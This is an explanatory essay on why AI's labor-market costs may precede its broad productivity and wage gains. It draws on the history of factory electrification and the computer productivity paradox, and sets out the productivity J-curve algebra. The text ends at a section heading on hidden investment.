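# The Delay Between AI's Disruptive Costs and Its Productivity Gains

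## What the timing claim says

Steam power, electricity and computing each took decades to change how most of the economy works. Firms had to rebuild plants, retrain staff and learn what the new machines were good for, and in the meantime some workers lost their trades. Economists call these inventions general-purpose technologies, and many now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become one. If it does, AI may also follow the same pattern, in which losses came early and most people's gains came late.

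AI's costs may fall early on identifiable people, such as a call-center worker whose employer stops hiring or a translator whose rates drop. The gains may arrive later and spread thinly, as slightly cheaper goods, slightly better services and slightly higher pay for nearly everybody. Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in an October 2025 speech, *Innovation at the Speed of AI*, "The disruptions come first; the benefits take time." Waller pointed out that when cars arrived, anyone could see that saddlemakers would lose work, but few could see that the same skills would be used to make car seats, or that car plants would employ far more people at better pay.

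The claim is about when the costs and gains arrive, not how large they are. A technology whose gains eventually exceed its costs many times over can still leave some people worse off for the first fifteen years. The timing alone doesn't determine the right policy either. Waller concluded that policymakers must let the disruption happen and trust that the long-run benefits will exceed the short-run costs. Someone who accepts the same order of events could conclude that governments should compensate the losers until the gains arrive.

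### The terms

A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. The definition goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1992 paper *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, where the last condition means that progress in the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) judges that AI probably qualifies, partly because it is a new method of making inventions.

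Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use across firms and households, and it happens in degrees. *Notes from the AI frontier* describes a 2018 McKinsey Global Institute model that separates companies that try one kind of AI in one department from companies that absorb every kind throughout the organization. In the model's average run, about 70 percent of companies use at least one of five types of AI by 2030, but fewer than half have absorbed all five. A survey that counts anyone who has tried a tool will therefore greatly overstate the diffusion that matters for output.

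Displacement means the loss of jobs, hiring or earnings because a technology takes over tasks that employers paid people to do. It includes jobs that firms never advertise, which are harder to count than layoffs. New technologies also create tasks that people do better than machines. Kishtainy's examples are the work of telephone operators and software designers. Displacement can therefore be heavy in one occupation while total employment barely changes.

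Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined, including labor and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official American figures, sets out how the two relate in a handbook chapter, *Office of Productivity and Technology*. In growth rates, approximately:

labor productivity growth = TFP growth + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + (labor's share × growth in labor composition)

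Labor composition here means the skill and experience of the workforce. The middle term matters a good deal for AI because building data centers can raise labor productivity without any gain in efficiency. If capital's share is 40 percent and a country's new data centers raise capital per hour by 3 percent in a year, labor productivity rises by 1.2 percent. A rise in output per hour is therefore weaker evidence that AI is making the economy more efficient than a rise in TFP would be. Both measures can also be misleading while firms are still reorganizing, because much of their spending on reorganization isn't recorded as investment. Economists call this distortion the productivity J-curve.

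### Three dates and two lags

Arguments about whether AI is "paying off" often confuse three dates. The cost date is when displacement begins. The productivity date is when output per hour clearly rises across the economy. The household date is when typical households gain through higher wages after inflation, lower prices or better services.

We can estimate two lags between these dates from history. The productivity lag is the time from a technology's commercial start to a clear rise in economy-wide productivity. The wage lag is the time from that rise to a comparable rise in typical real wages. The delay between the first losses and the wage gains is the sum of the two lags minus the time between the commercial start and the first losses.

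In an invented example, an economy has one million workers who each earn $50,000 a year. In year 1, employers use a new technology to eliminate 1 job in 100. The 10,000 people who held those jobs spend a year out of work and then find new ones that pay 20 percent less. Output per hour does not improve for seven years. From year 8 it is 2 percent higher than it would have been without the technology, but the extra income goes to the owners of firms. From year 15, typical wages are also 2 percent higher.

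The productivity lag is eight years, the wage lag is seven, and workers bear the costs for fourteen years before wages rise. In that time each displaced worker loses $180,000, made up of a full year's pay and then $10,000 a year for thirteen years. The raise is worth $1,000 a year to the typical worker, or about a billion dollars a year across the whole economy. By the end of year 16, the raises have roughly matched the displaced workers' total losses, but a worker who was 55 in year 1 has probably retired. The technology has been a success on paper, though the people who gained from it are mostly not the people who lost money.

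If output per hour rose in year 2 instead of year 8 and nothing else changed, the productivity lag would shrink to two years, which would be remarkably fast for a general-purpose technology. The wage lag would grow to thirteen years, and outcomes for displaced workers and the typical household would not change.

This can happen because the two lags have different causes. The productivity lag depends on diffusion and reorganization. When only a few industries use a technology, even a large improvement in those industries barely raises national productivity. For example, an industry that makes 3 percent of national output and raises its productivity by a third adds only 1 percent to the total. Kishtainy reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that, for this reason, steam did not raise British productivity appreciably until after 1830. The wage lag depends on how much employers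 need workers once output has risen, which depends on whether the technology creates new tasks as well as taking over old ones. In early industrial Britain, output per worker rose for decades while real wages stagnated, an episode historians call Engels' pause. Kishtainy notes that real wages in many leading economies have also been flat since the late twentieth century despite productivity gains.

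The American figures for 2026 show the same kind of separation on a small scale. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose 2.2 percent over the year to the second quarter, while hourly compensation after inflation fell 0.1 percent, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Workers' share of output was 52.9 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Two later BLS notices update the comparison, with *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covering the third quarter and *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent* running to September. Median weekly earnings, which can reflect ordinary pay better than averages do, also fell after inflation in the third quarter, as Chinn (2026) showed in *Real Weekly Earnings Down in Q3*. Nicole Cervi, an economist at the bank Wells Fargo, asked "who's really benefiting from it?" in Marketplace's *What continued productivity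 growth might say about this economy* (2026).

These figures don't establish when AI's productivity gains begin. BLS does not attribute the growth to AI, and the average rate since the end of 2019, 2.1 percent a year, is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947. The gap between output and pay also has other causes. BLS recorded a 4.7 percent rise over the year in the price of business output, against a 1.4 percent rise in labor costs per unit, so a good part of the fall in labor's share came through prices. Cervi's explanation was that few people are changing jobs, which is how many workers get a raise. Still, the figures show that productivity can grow at a respectable rate for a year while typical pay shrinks.

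Households also gain in ways other than higher wages. A better diagnosis or a free tutor improves people's lives without raising anyone's pay, and Waller expects many of AI's benefits to be of this kind, outside the market and gross domestic product (GDP). The wage lag may therefore overstate how long households wait to benefit. It is still the better measure for comparing eras, because historians have wage series for the nineteenth century but no similar series for these other benefits.

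### An early statement of the claim

In September 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Jacques Bughin of the McKinsey Global Institute and Nicolas van Zeebroeck of the Université libre de Bruxelles argued in Project Syndicate's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI* that AI would bring "short-term pain before long-term gains". They warned that if the pain coincided with frustration over who was getting the benefits, it might set off a backlash against AI itself.

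In the McKinsey model they used, AI would add about $13 trillion to world output by 2030, or roughly 1.2 percent a year to GDP growth. The contribution would start small and by 2030 would be at least three times what it was in the first five years. They attributed the slow start to transition costs, which the column, as reprinted in The New Times of Rwanda, put at 80 percent of the gross potential gains after five years and one-third by 2030. So of every $100 that AI could have added, $20 would have been left after these costs in the early 2020s and about $67 at the end of the decade.

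In Bughin and van Zeebroeck's model, the harm comes mostly from some companies and workers losing ground to others, and they did not expect mass unemployment. Companies that fully adopt AI double their cash flow by 2030, while companies that never adopt it lose about 20 percent of theirs. Jobs that consist of repetitive tasks and need little digital skill shrink from about 40 percent of employment to about 30 percent, and their share of all wages falls from 33 percent to 20 percent. Dividing wage share by employment share, a calculation not in their column, implies that average pay in those jobs would drop from about 83 percent of the general average to about 67 percent.

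The simulation carries little weight as a forecast. A companion column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research, describes the figures as directional rather than as predictions, and the model covered the AI of its day, such as computer vision and virtual assistants. Its transition costs also combine retraining, temporary unemployment benefits and the reorganization of firms. A company that spends heavily on reorganization in 2020 and profits in 2028 has made an ordinary investment. Only costs borne by people who never see the return fit the timing claim, and the 80 percent figure does not separate them out.

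The political argument is more convincing than the numbers. According to VoxEU, the combination of invisible early benefits and visible disruption may be enough on its own to turn people against adopting AI. Such a backlash would slow diffusion and further delay the productivity gains.

### Two weak points

Waller makes two separate claims, that disruption happens before the benefits and that lost jobs are easier to see than new ones. If new jobs appear at the same time as the old ones vanish, but nobody credits AI for them, the costs only seem to come first. This difference may hardly matter for predicting how people vote, but it matters a lot for estimating the length of the delay. It is also hard to date when the costs begin. In November 2026 Marketplace described an American labor market with few layoffs and weak hiring, which would fit AI displacing workers through unfilled vacancies,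 but would also fit a cautious economy with no AI. And some gains clearly arrive at once, for anyone who gets useful work out of a cheap AI service today.

The claim's other weakness is its reliance on the past. There have been only a handful of general-purpose technologies, and each delay had partly its own causes. The delays also seem to be getting shorter. Half of American homes had electricity by 1920, about forty years after it was a curiosity for the rich. By Waller's count, personal computers took 20 years to become widespread, the internet 12 and smartphones 6. Kishtainy observes that computing raised productivity faster than steam had, and that AI may be faster still.

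Faster adoption does not determine how long the costs precede the benefits, though. Waller ended the speech by saying that both the disruptions and the benefits will arrive sooner. Asked about it afterwards, Waller said "we'll see the job losses before we really see the new jobs", American Banker reported. Both statements can be true. If AI halves every interval in the invented example, the fourteen-year delay between costs and benefits becomes seven years. If it halves only the time to the first losses and the time to higher productivity, and wages still take seven years to follow, the delay is ten and a half years.

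## Why electric factories took four decades to pay off

Economists who study delayed productivity gains often start with electricity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to a History News Network account of the economic historian Paul David's work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of an electric motor to run machinery in American manufacturing to probably 1883. Yet productivity in American factories did not take off until after 1919, a lag of a little under forty years, although engineers had reliable motors for nearly all of that time.

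### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine powered all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the full length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from the countershafts to the machines. Belts to other floors passed through holes in the ceilings, which also let fires spread.

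Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required, and owners stacked several floors around the engine. The whole network of shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. By various estimates, just keeping the shafts moving took between about a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Machine operators also spent part of each day aligning belts and filling drip oilers, of which a large plant had thousands.

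At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone. When a Columbia University professor visited the Ponemah textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, its motors stood in the basement next to the engines they had replaced. One of them drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Getting power from a dam upriver was convenient for the mill, but the weavers' work hardly changed. A shoe factory in Maine still ran this way in 1962.

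In the 1890s some firms moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 departments. A manager could shut down one department, or run it at night, without turning the shafts in all the others. Devine found that coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so the savings were, at best, less than 1 percent of that cost.

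Unit drive, which put a separate motor on each machine, was hardly worth installing for the savings on power alone. Each motor had to be big enough for its machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as it did with group drive. S. M. Vauclain, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said the company would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

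The large gains came from what owners could do once the shafts were gone. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved forward instead of back and forth. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so firms could build light, single-story factories where overhead cranes could travel anywhere. A worker could stop or adjust one machine while the rest kept running, and a breakdown stopped only that machine. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers, who often said their output had risen 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These were enthusiasts reporting to a technical society, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

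Factory records from North Carolina show a smaller gain. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, followed individual cotton mills between 1912 and 1926 and compared those that switched to electricity with those that did not. Switching raised output per worker by about 10 percent and TFP by about 9 percent. Extra machinery and power explain little of this, so reorganization is the most likely source. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1 percent more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this pattern if the gain came from removing the shafts, but the comparison is only suggestive because it does not adjust for lasting differences between mills, such as better management.

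### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how long the gain took to appear in the totals.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from a rarity to supplying more than half of the power for factory machinery. Output per hour rose 14 percent in the first of those decades and 12 percent in the second. Someone who checked the figures in 1919 could reasonably have concluded that electricity made no difference to productivity. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose 72 percent, and output per unit of capital, which had fallen for four decades, rose by half.

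TFP accelerated just as sharply. David and Wright (2003) estimate in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that manufacturing TFP grew 0.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1919 and 5.3 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. In the private economy as a whole, TFP rose about 22 percent over the later decade, or roughly 2 percent a year. TFP growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups, and the exception, transportation equipment, had already had unusually fast growth in the decade before. Such a broad acceleration points to a cause that most factories shared rather than to a few inventions in a few industries.

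David made the case for electric motors in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a short 1990 paper. Comparing industries, David statistically tied about half of the acceleration to the growth of secondary motors, which drive the machinery inside a plant. David and Wright later found that industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital, and that this relationship strengthened during the 1920s. Other researchers have found smaller effects, and Damron puts the range in the literature at a quarter to a half of manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s.

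### Why owners waited

According to David and Wright, the delay occurred mainly because replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable. Suppose a steam-powered mill spends 90 cents on wages, cotton and coal for each yard of cloth. A new electric mill would spend only 75 cents, but its owner would also have to pay 20 cents a yard for the building and machines. The steam mill's owner has already paid for those, so keeping the old mill is cheaper, at 90 cents a yard instead of 95. The owner switches to electricity only when the old plant wears out, because a new steam mill would also cost 20 cents a yard to build and equip. A newcomer with no mill would choose electricity immediately.

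After 1915, the great majority of new cotton mills in North Carolina started with electricity, well before it became the industry's main power source. Of the 136 mills Damron counted entering after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity, and three of those had bought an existing factory. In 1929, North Carolina's cotton mills got 77 percent of their power from purchased electricity, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

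High investment in the 1920s gave many firms a reason to build new factories, and by then the other things they needed were available. Inflation-adjusted electricity rates had fallen substantially since about 1914 to 1917, as utilities built large central stations and connected them over wider areas. Toolmakers had slowly begun to design machines around motors, although a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Redesigning a plant also took engineers' time, a cost that official investment figures largely leave out.

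Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) make the strongest challenge to this explanation in *Powering Up Productivity*, arguing that the main obstacle was the price and reach of electricity, because early power lines could not carry it far at a reasonable cost. Using census data on industries in large American cities from 1890 to 1940, they compared counties within 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant with counties farther away. By 1900, the labor productivity of industries with high energy needs, relative to those with low needs, had grown about 4 percent more in the nearby counties, and by 1920 about 11 percent more. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries alone, the gains did not show up until 1930, which is the familiar long lag.

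A mill in Columbia, South Carolina, adopted electric motors in 1894 because the river bank was too steep to use the water's power directly. General Electric had to build motors at least six times as powerful as any it had made before, but the mill did not need decades to learn how to use them.

Both explanations probably hold. Damron found that factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, and that established mills held on to their existing equipment. But cheap local power cannot explain the 1920s surge on its own. The advantage of being near a hydroelectric plant stopped growing around 1920, just when national productivity took off, so whatever drove the surge must have reached counties both near and far from these plants. Fiszbein and colleagues do show that the forty-year delay is a national average over a few places that gained early and many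 that had to wait for affordable power.

The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Alternating current, which made long-distance transmission economical, became the standard only around 1895. Counted from then, the delay is about 25 years.

### War, wages and managers

If electrification caused the surge, other countries should have had one too. David and Wright compared estimates of TFP growth in manufacturing for the United States with those for Britain and Japan, though the periods do not match exactly.

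| Country | Before | During the surge | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% a year (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | just under 2% (1929–37) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–37) | not given |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |

All three sped up after the First World War, and in Britain, as in the United States, output per unit of capital rose after a long decline. The two later adopters also moved faster once they started. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan, using borrowed technology, had completed more of the transition than the United States by 1930, and its small workshops often went straight from hand work to small electric motors without using steam first. David and Wright conclude that a follower can skip many of the leader's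 mistakes. The American lag thus reflects the time it took to work out what a good electric factory looked like.

Japan's steadier growth also led David and Wright to suspect that the war had held up American investment in unit drive, leaving a backlog that firms cleared in the 1920s. If so, the war caused part of the forty-year delay. The evidence for this is thin, because an older set of Japanese estimates, which they acknowledge but do not prefer, shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years on either side. More fundamentally, Ristuccia and Solomou questioned in a 2014 comparison of five industrial countries whether electrification brought the productivity benefits that others credit to it. Their work is cited in a footnote in *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity and AI as military technologies.

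American labor also became more expensive at about the same time. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived from Europe in the decade before 1914. The war stopped that flow, and legislation in 1920 and 1924 ended it permanently. After 1920, hourly wages in industry, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Workers changed jobs less often and employers hired more selectively. In David and Wright's account, these changes reinforced electrification. A stoppage is costly in a plant where materials move continuously, so employers had more reason to keep experienced, reliable workers, and higher wages gave them more reason to redesign the work.

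Britain is a useful check on this argument because industrial wages rose about as fast there as in the United States between 1913 and 1924, but productivity responded much less. David and Wright suggest two reasons. American managers had long experience of operating with high wages, and American high schools were producing many literate, numerate recruits whom factories could easily train, while Britain's apprenticeship system was in decline and nothing had replaced it. These explanations are plausible, but with only three countries to compare, it is hard to separate them from other differences, such as Britain's loss of export markets and its overvalued currency.

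Management was changing as well. Devine's 1982 report *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* cites the historian Alfred Chandler, who wrote that large companies run by salaried managers matured in the same years. Devine's examples include Ford, which in the early 1920s cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Ford had developed the moving assembly line just before the war and openly promoted it, and it spread quickly through the 1920s. Wires suited an assembly line better than shafts did, so it is hard to separate electricity's share of the gain from that of Ford's engineers.

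This overlap limits what the case can tell us about other technologies. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) draws only the modest lesson that technical capability, commercial scale and labor-market adjustment are separate stages. David and Wright, who wrote when many people hoped that computers would repeat the 1920s, thought it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but they did not think it fair to predict a date for the gains. They also warned that statistical resemblances between eras "are more likely than not to be mere matters of coincidence".

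### What happened to the workers

During electrification, American industrial wages jumped before most of the productivity surge, so by the definition used here there was hardly a wage lag. But David and Wright attribute the jump to the end of mass immigration and to the swing from wartime inflation to sharp deflation in 1920 and 1921. Electrification is therefore little evidence that a new technology raises typical pay promptly when employers have plenty of workers to choose from.

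Records from individual factories give a closer measure of electricity's own effect. In the cotton mills Damron studied, the number of employees did not change significantly after a mill electrified. Pay rose about 4.5 percent for the best-paid men and about 3 percent for the best-paid women, while the lowest-paid men and women gained nothing. Each worker also tended more machinery, and in the 1920s textile workers complained about the "stretch-out", the pressure to run more machines at once.

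Among 1,140 non-textile plants that Damron matched between 1915 and 1920, those that electrified raised output per worker by about 25 percent and average pay by about 17 percent. Some of the rise in average pay may reflect a change in whom the plants employed rather than raises for individual workers.

The losses were easier to see by occupation. In the industries and counties that electricity reached first, Fiszbein and colleagues found that the share of skilled craftsmen fell and the share of low-skill production workers rose. By their estimates, electricity created more jobs than it destroyed, but the new ones paid less. Earlier work by Rowena Gray, which Damron summarizes, also found falling demand for skilled blue-collar workers, along with rising demand for clerical and manual ones. These results seem to conflict with Damron's finding that the best-paid mill workers gained most, but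 the studies measure different things. The North Carolina reports give the highest and lowest wages in each mill but not the workers' occupations, and a craftsman who left the trade would not appear in them.

Employment grew with productivity in towns where firms were small, but not where they were large. Fiszbein and colleagues argue that small firms passed the savings from cheaper power on to customers through lower prices and sold more, whereas large firms faced less competition and kept more of the savings as profit. Workers' share of output also fell in the early years, although the estimate is statistically significant only for 1920.

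For the country as a whole, some of the disruption from electricity came about a decade before the broad productivity gain. The decline in craftsmen's share of jobs was already visible by roughly 1910, within about ten years of electricity's arrival in manufacturing, but the national productivity surge did not begin until after 1919. In the places where the disruption happened, there was no such gap, because productivity rose as soon as cheap power arrived. Craftsmen's share of jobs could also have fallen without layoffs. Total employment was growing, so some of the decline may have come from factories hiring machine tenders instead of training new craftsmen, which would have kept young workers from learning a trade without putting older craftsmen out of work.

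## Why computers raised productivity late

Paul David's 1990 paper on electric motors was partly an attempt to explain why computers did not seem to have raised productivity. On July 12, 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His remark carried weight because he had devised the usual method of calculating TFP growth. American businesses had been buying computers since the 1950s, yet productivity growth had slowed sharply since the early 1970s. Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

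Output per hour later grew quickly for about a decade, then slowed again.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 3.4% a year |
| 1979–97 | 1.2% |
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3.0% |
| 2010s | about 1.5% |

The first two figures come from *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, and the last two from *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 essay by the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Output per hour doubles in about 21 years at 3.4 percent annual growth, and in 58 years at 1.2 percent. TFP growth slowed even more, from 1.9 percent a year between 1949 and 1973 to 0.2 percent afterwards, according to BLS estimates in Triplett (1999), *Economic Statistics, the New Economy, and the Productivity Slowdown*. Erik Brynjolfsson noted in a 1993 review, *The Productivity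 Paradox of Information Technology*, that the computing power in use in the American economy rose more than a hundredfold over roughly the same period.

The productivity gains from computers came about fifteen years after the personal computer went on general sale around 1981, and more than forty years after the first commercial mainframes of the early 1950s. The longer lag is about the same as electricity's. The shorter one better indicates how long ordinary offices needed, because few of them could have used a mainframe.

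### How much computing there was

When Solow wrote, computers were not yet everywhere. About one in four American workers used a computer in mid-1987, and about half did a decade later, according to a late-1990s essay in The New York Review of Books. In one sample of businesses, the share that invested in computers was about 40 percent in 1977 and later rose to more than 80 percent.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reviews the common explanations, the first of which is that computers and related equipment were too small a part of GDP and of the capital stock to move the national figures much. For example, if computers earn 1 percent of national income and the stock of them grows 20 percent a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, the product of the two. If the stock keeps growing at that rate until computers earn 3 percent of income, they add 0.6 points,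 enough to notice in the national totals.

The economist Daniel Sichel calculated that computers contributed only about 5 percent of U.S. economic growth between 1970 and 1992, as the newsletter Left Business Observer reported. Other kinds of capital contributed nearly seven times as much. *The Productivity Payoff of Computers* (Bakos 1998), a review of Sichel's book, cites estimates that information technology made up 30 percent of new capital investment. Computers could take such a large share of investment and still contribute little to growth because they become obsolete within a few years, so much of each year's spending replaces old machines and adds little to the stock.

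The historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam was slow to raise British productivity. He calculated that information and communications technology (ICT) contributed more to American growth over 25 years than steam had to growth over a comparable period, and at least as much as electricity. The economics website Econlib (2007) quotes his conclusion that the paradox "stems largely from unrealistic expectations".

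The small-share explanation is convincing for the 1970s and 1980s, but it has two gaps. Sichel assumed that computers earned the same return as other capital, so the method could not detect an extra payoff from using them well. The explanation also addresses only one of the two puzzles in Solow's sentence, why computers did not raise productivity growth, and leaves the slowdown unexplained. A technology too small to raise national productivity growth was also too small to lower it by two percentage points, so most of the slump after 1973 must have had other causes.

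### What the statistics missed

Many economists suspected that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed. Service industries bought a lot of computers, and their output is hard to measure. If statisticians estimate a bank's output from the hours its staff work, the bank's measured productivity cannot rise, however many cash machines it installs. The figures can also miss benefits that households don't pay for. Econlib's example is Google, whose closest substitute in 1985 was an encyclopedia, a trip to the library or a few well-read friends.

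Such errors explain a slowdown only if they grew. If statisticians had missed one percentage point of growth every year since 1948, true growth in output per hour would have fallen from 4.4 percent to 2.2 percent, a drop as large as the one in the official series. The errors probably did grow somewhat as services became a larger part of the economy, but they would have had to grow far more to account for the whole drop. The boom is further evidence against this explanation, because statisticians recorded much faster growth after 1995 in an economy with even more services and computers. Their methods could evidently detect a large gain.

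Triplett also considered an error in the opposite direction. To compare a 1987 computer with a 1977 one, statisticians adjust its price for speed and memory. The adjusted price fell very fast, and critics thought the adjustment exaggerated the decline. If they were right, businesses had bought less real computing power than the figures showed, and there was less of a paradox to explain.

### Computer makers and retailers

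In the early 1990s, some economists suggested that computers mainly helped firms take business from each other. A store that uses its sales records to attract a rival's customers becomes more productive, but the rival is left with idle staff, and the two stores together sell no more than before. Other economists thought that managers had bought computers unwisely. Both ideas became harder to defend once national productivity began growing much faster, and economists began to argue about which industries were responsible.

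Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued in 2000 that the lasting part of the productivity acceleration came almost entirely from the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. After adjusting for the business cycle, he found no acceleration in the 88 percent of the private economy outside durable manufacturing. On this account, American factories had become much better at making computers, but the customers who bought them had gained little.

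In a 2001 study, the McKinsey Global Institute traced nearly all of the acceleration in productivity growth after 1995 to six industries, including retail, wholesale and securities trading as well as computer and semiconductor manufacturing. Large retail chains used scanners and shared sales data with suppliers to carry less stock and move more goods per worker, and competitors had to copy them or shrink. McKinsey gave much of the credit to competition and better management, and considered computers only one of the causes.

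Both studies appeared while the boom was still under way. Investment in computer hardware fell after the dot-com crash, but output per hour kept growing fast until 2004, which is hard to explain if the gains came mostly from making computers. Even so, the concentration matters for dating a lag, because a few industries can raise the national average strongly before most workplaces become more productive.

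### Slow reorganization

Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, and the same seems to have been true of offices and computers. An insurance company that put a computer on every desk but still sent each claim through six departments would save some typing. It would save more if one clerk could see the whole file and settle the claim alone, but that requires new software, retraining, and managers willing to abolish the departments in between. A chapter in *Organizational Linkages* (1994), a National Academies volume, lists ways organizations weaken or cancel the gains computers make possible, though some of these were still hypotheses with partial evidence.

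Reorganization can make the gains show up late in two ways. Firms may put it off, so the gains actually arrive late. Or they may already be reorganizing while the statistics understate their productivity, an effect called the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For a year, ten of them redesign the work while the other 90 make 90 units. Because the company still employs 100 people, its measured output per worker falls by 10 percent. When the ten return, the 100 workers make 115 units a year. Measured productivity has risen 28 percent from its lowest point, but only 15 percent from where it started.

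The fall is partly an accounting effect. If the ten workers had spent the year building a new office, statisticians would have counted the office as output. The redesign is also an asset that will help produce goods for years, but standard accounts treat the workers' wages as a cost and record no output from their work. If the redesign is worth the ten units it cost, the company's true output that year was 100 and its productivity did not fall. Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say* reported in May 2026 that Goldman Sachs economists think companies are now booking their AI spending in the same way.

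The later rise is also partly an accounting effect. The company now uses its ten units of redesign as capital, which has a yearly cost. If a normal return plus wear and tear comes to 20 percent a year, two of the 15 extra units cover that cost and 13 are a gain in efficiency. If the ten workers had needed five years, the company would have invested 50 units and the yearly cost would be ten, leaving a gain of only five. An outside observer would see the same 15 percent gain in both cases.

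Some of the fall is real, because customers could buy only 90 units that year rather than 100, as happens whenever a society invests instead of consuming. If the redesign fails, the ten units are lost, whatever accounting method is used.

Changes in measured productivity, or the lack of them, are not evidence of whether a technology is hurting workers. All 100 people in the example kept their jobs and pay through the worst year. If the company had instead laid off ten people and changed nothing else, the remaining 90 would have made 90 units and measured productivity would not have changed, even though ten people had lost their livelihoods.

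### The J-curve in equations

Syverson worked out the general case with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. The published version is Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, and the full derivation is in their working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), which they revised in 2020. They begin with ordinary growth accounting:

Y = A F(K, L)

Here Y is measured output, K is capital, L is labor and A is TFP. With r as the price of using capital and w as the wage, rK/Y and wL/Y are the shares of output that go to capital and labor. If g stands for a growth rate, TFP growth is the part of output growth that the growth of inputs does not explain:

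g_A = g_Y − (rK/Y) g_K − (wL/Y) g_L

They then add a stock of intangible capital, U, which consists of things like new procedures and trained staff. Firms add I_U to this stock each year, and φ is the price of a unit of it relative to ordinary output. Starred letters are the true values:

Y + φI_U = A∗ F∗(K, U, L)

Intangible capital appears on both sides, because firms produce it and later use it. Counting it on both sides gives true TFP growth, where r_U is the price of using intangible capital and g_I is the growth rate of intangible investment:

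g_A∗ = (Y / (Y + φI_U)) × (g_Y − (rK/Y) g_K − (r_U U/Y) g_U − (wL/Y) g_L) + (φI_U / (Y + φI_U)) × g_I

Subtracting true growth from measured growth gives the error, Δ:

Δ = g_A − g_A∗ = (φI_U / (Y + φI_U)) × (g_Y − (rK/Y) g_K − (wL/Y) g_L − g_I) + (Y / (Y + φI_U)) × (r_U U/Y) × g_U

The part before the last plus sign represents output missing from the accounts. Its first fraction is hidden investment as a share of true output, and the bracket after it is measured TFP growth minus the growth of hidden investment. When a technology is new, firms' spending on reorganization grows much faster than TFP, so this part is negative and measured growth is too low. The part after the last plus sign represents input missing from the accounts. As the hidden capital builds up and earns a return, statisticians credit what it produces to efficiency, and measured growth is too high.

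The numbers in the table below are invented, but they show how the balance shifts.

| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden investment, share of true output | 2% | 5% |
| Growth of hidden investment | 30% a year | 3% |
| Return to hidden capital, relative to measured output | 0.5% | 8% |
| Growth of hidden capital | 25% a year | 6% |
| Measured TFP growth | 1.0% a year | 1.0% |
| True TFP growth | 1.46% a year | 0.64% |

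In the early years, the missing output lowers measured growth by 0.58 points and the missing input raises it by 0.12. In the later years, the missing output lowers it by 0.10 points and the missing input raises it by 0.46. If measured growth were 1 percent in both periods, true growth would have fallen by more than half.

The name "J-curve" comes from international trade, where a country's trade balance often worsens after it devalues its currency, then improves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the J shape follows from the economic assumption that firms must build a new kind of capital before they can use much of it, and not from the algebra alone.

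### How large the hidden investment was

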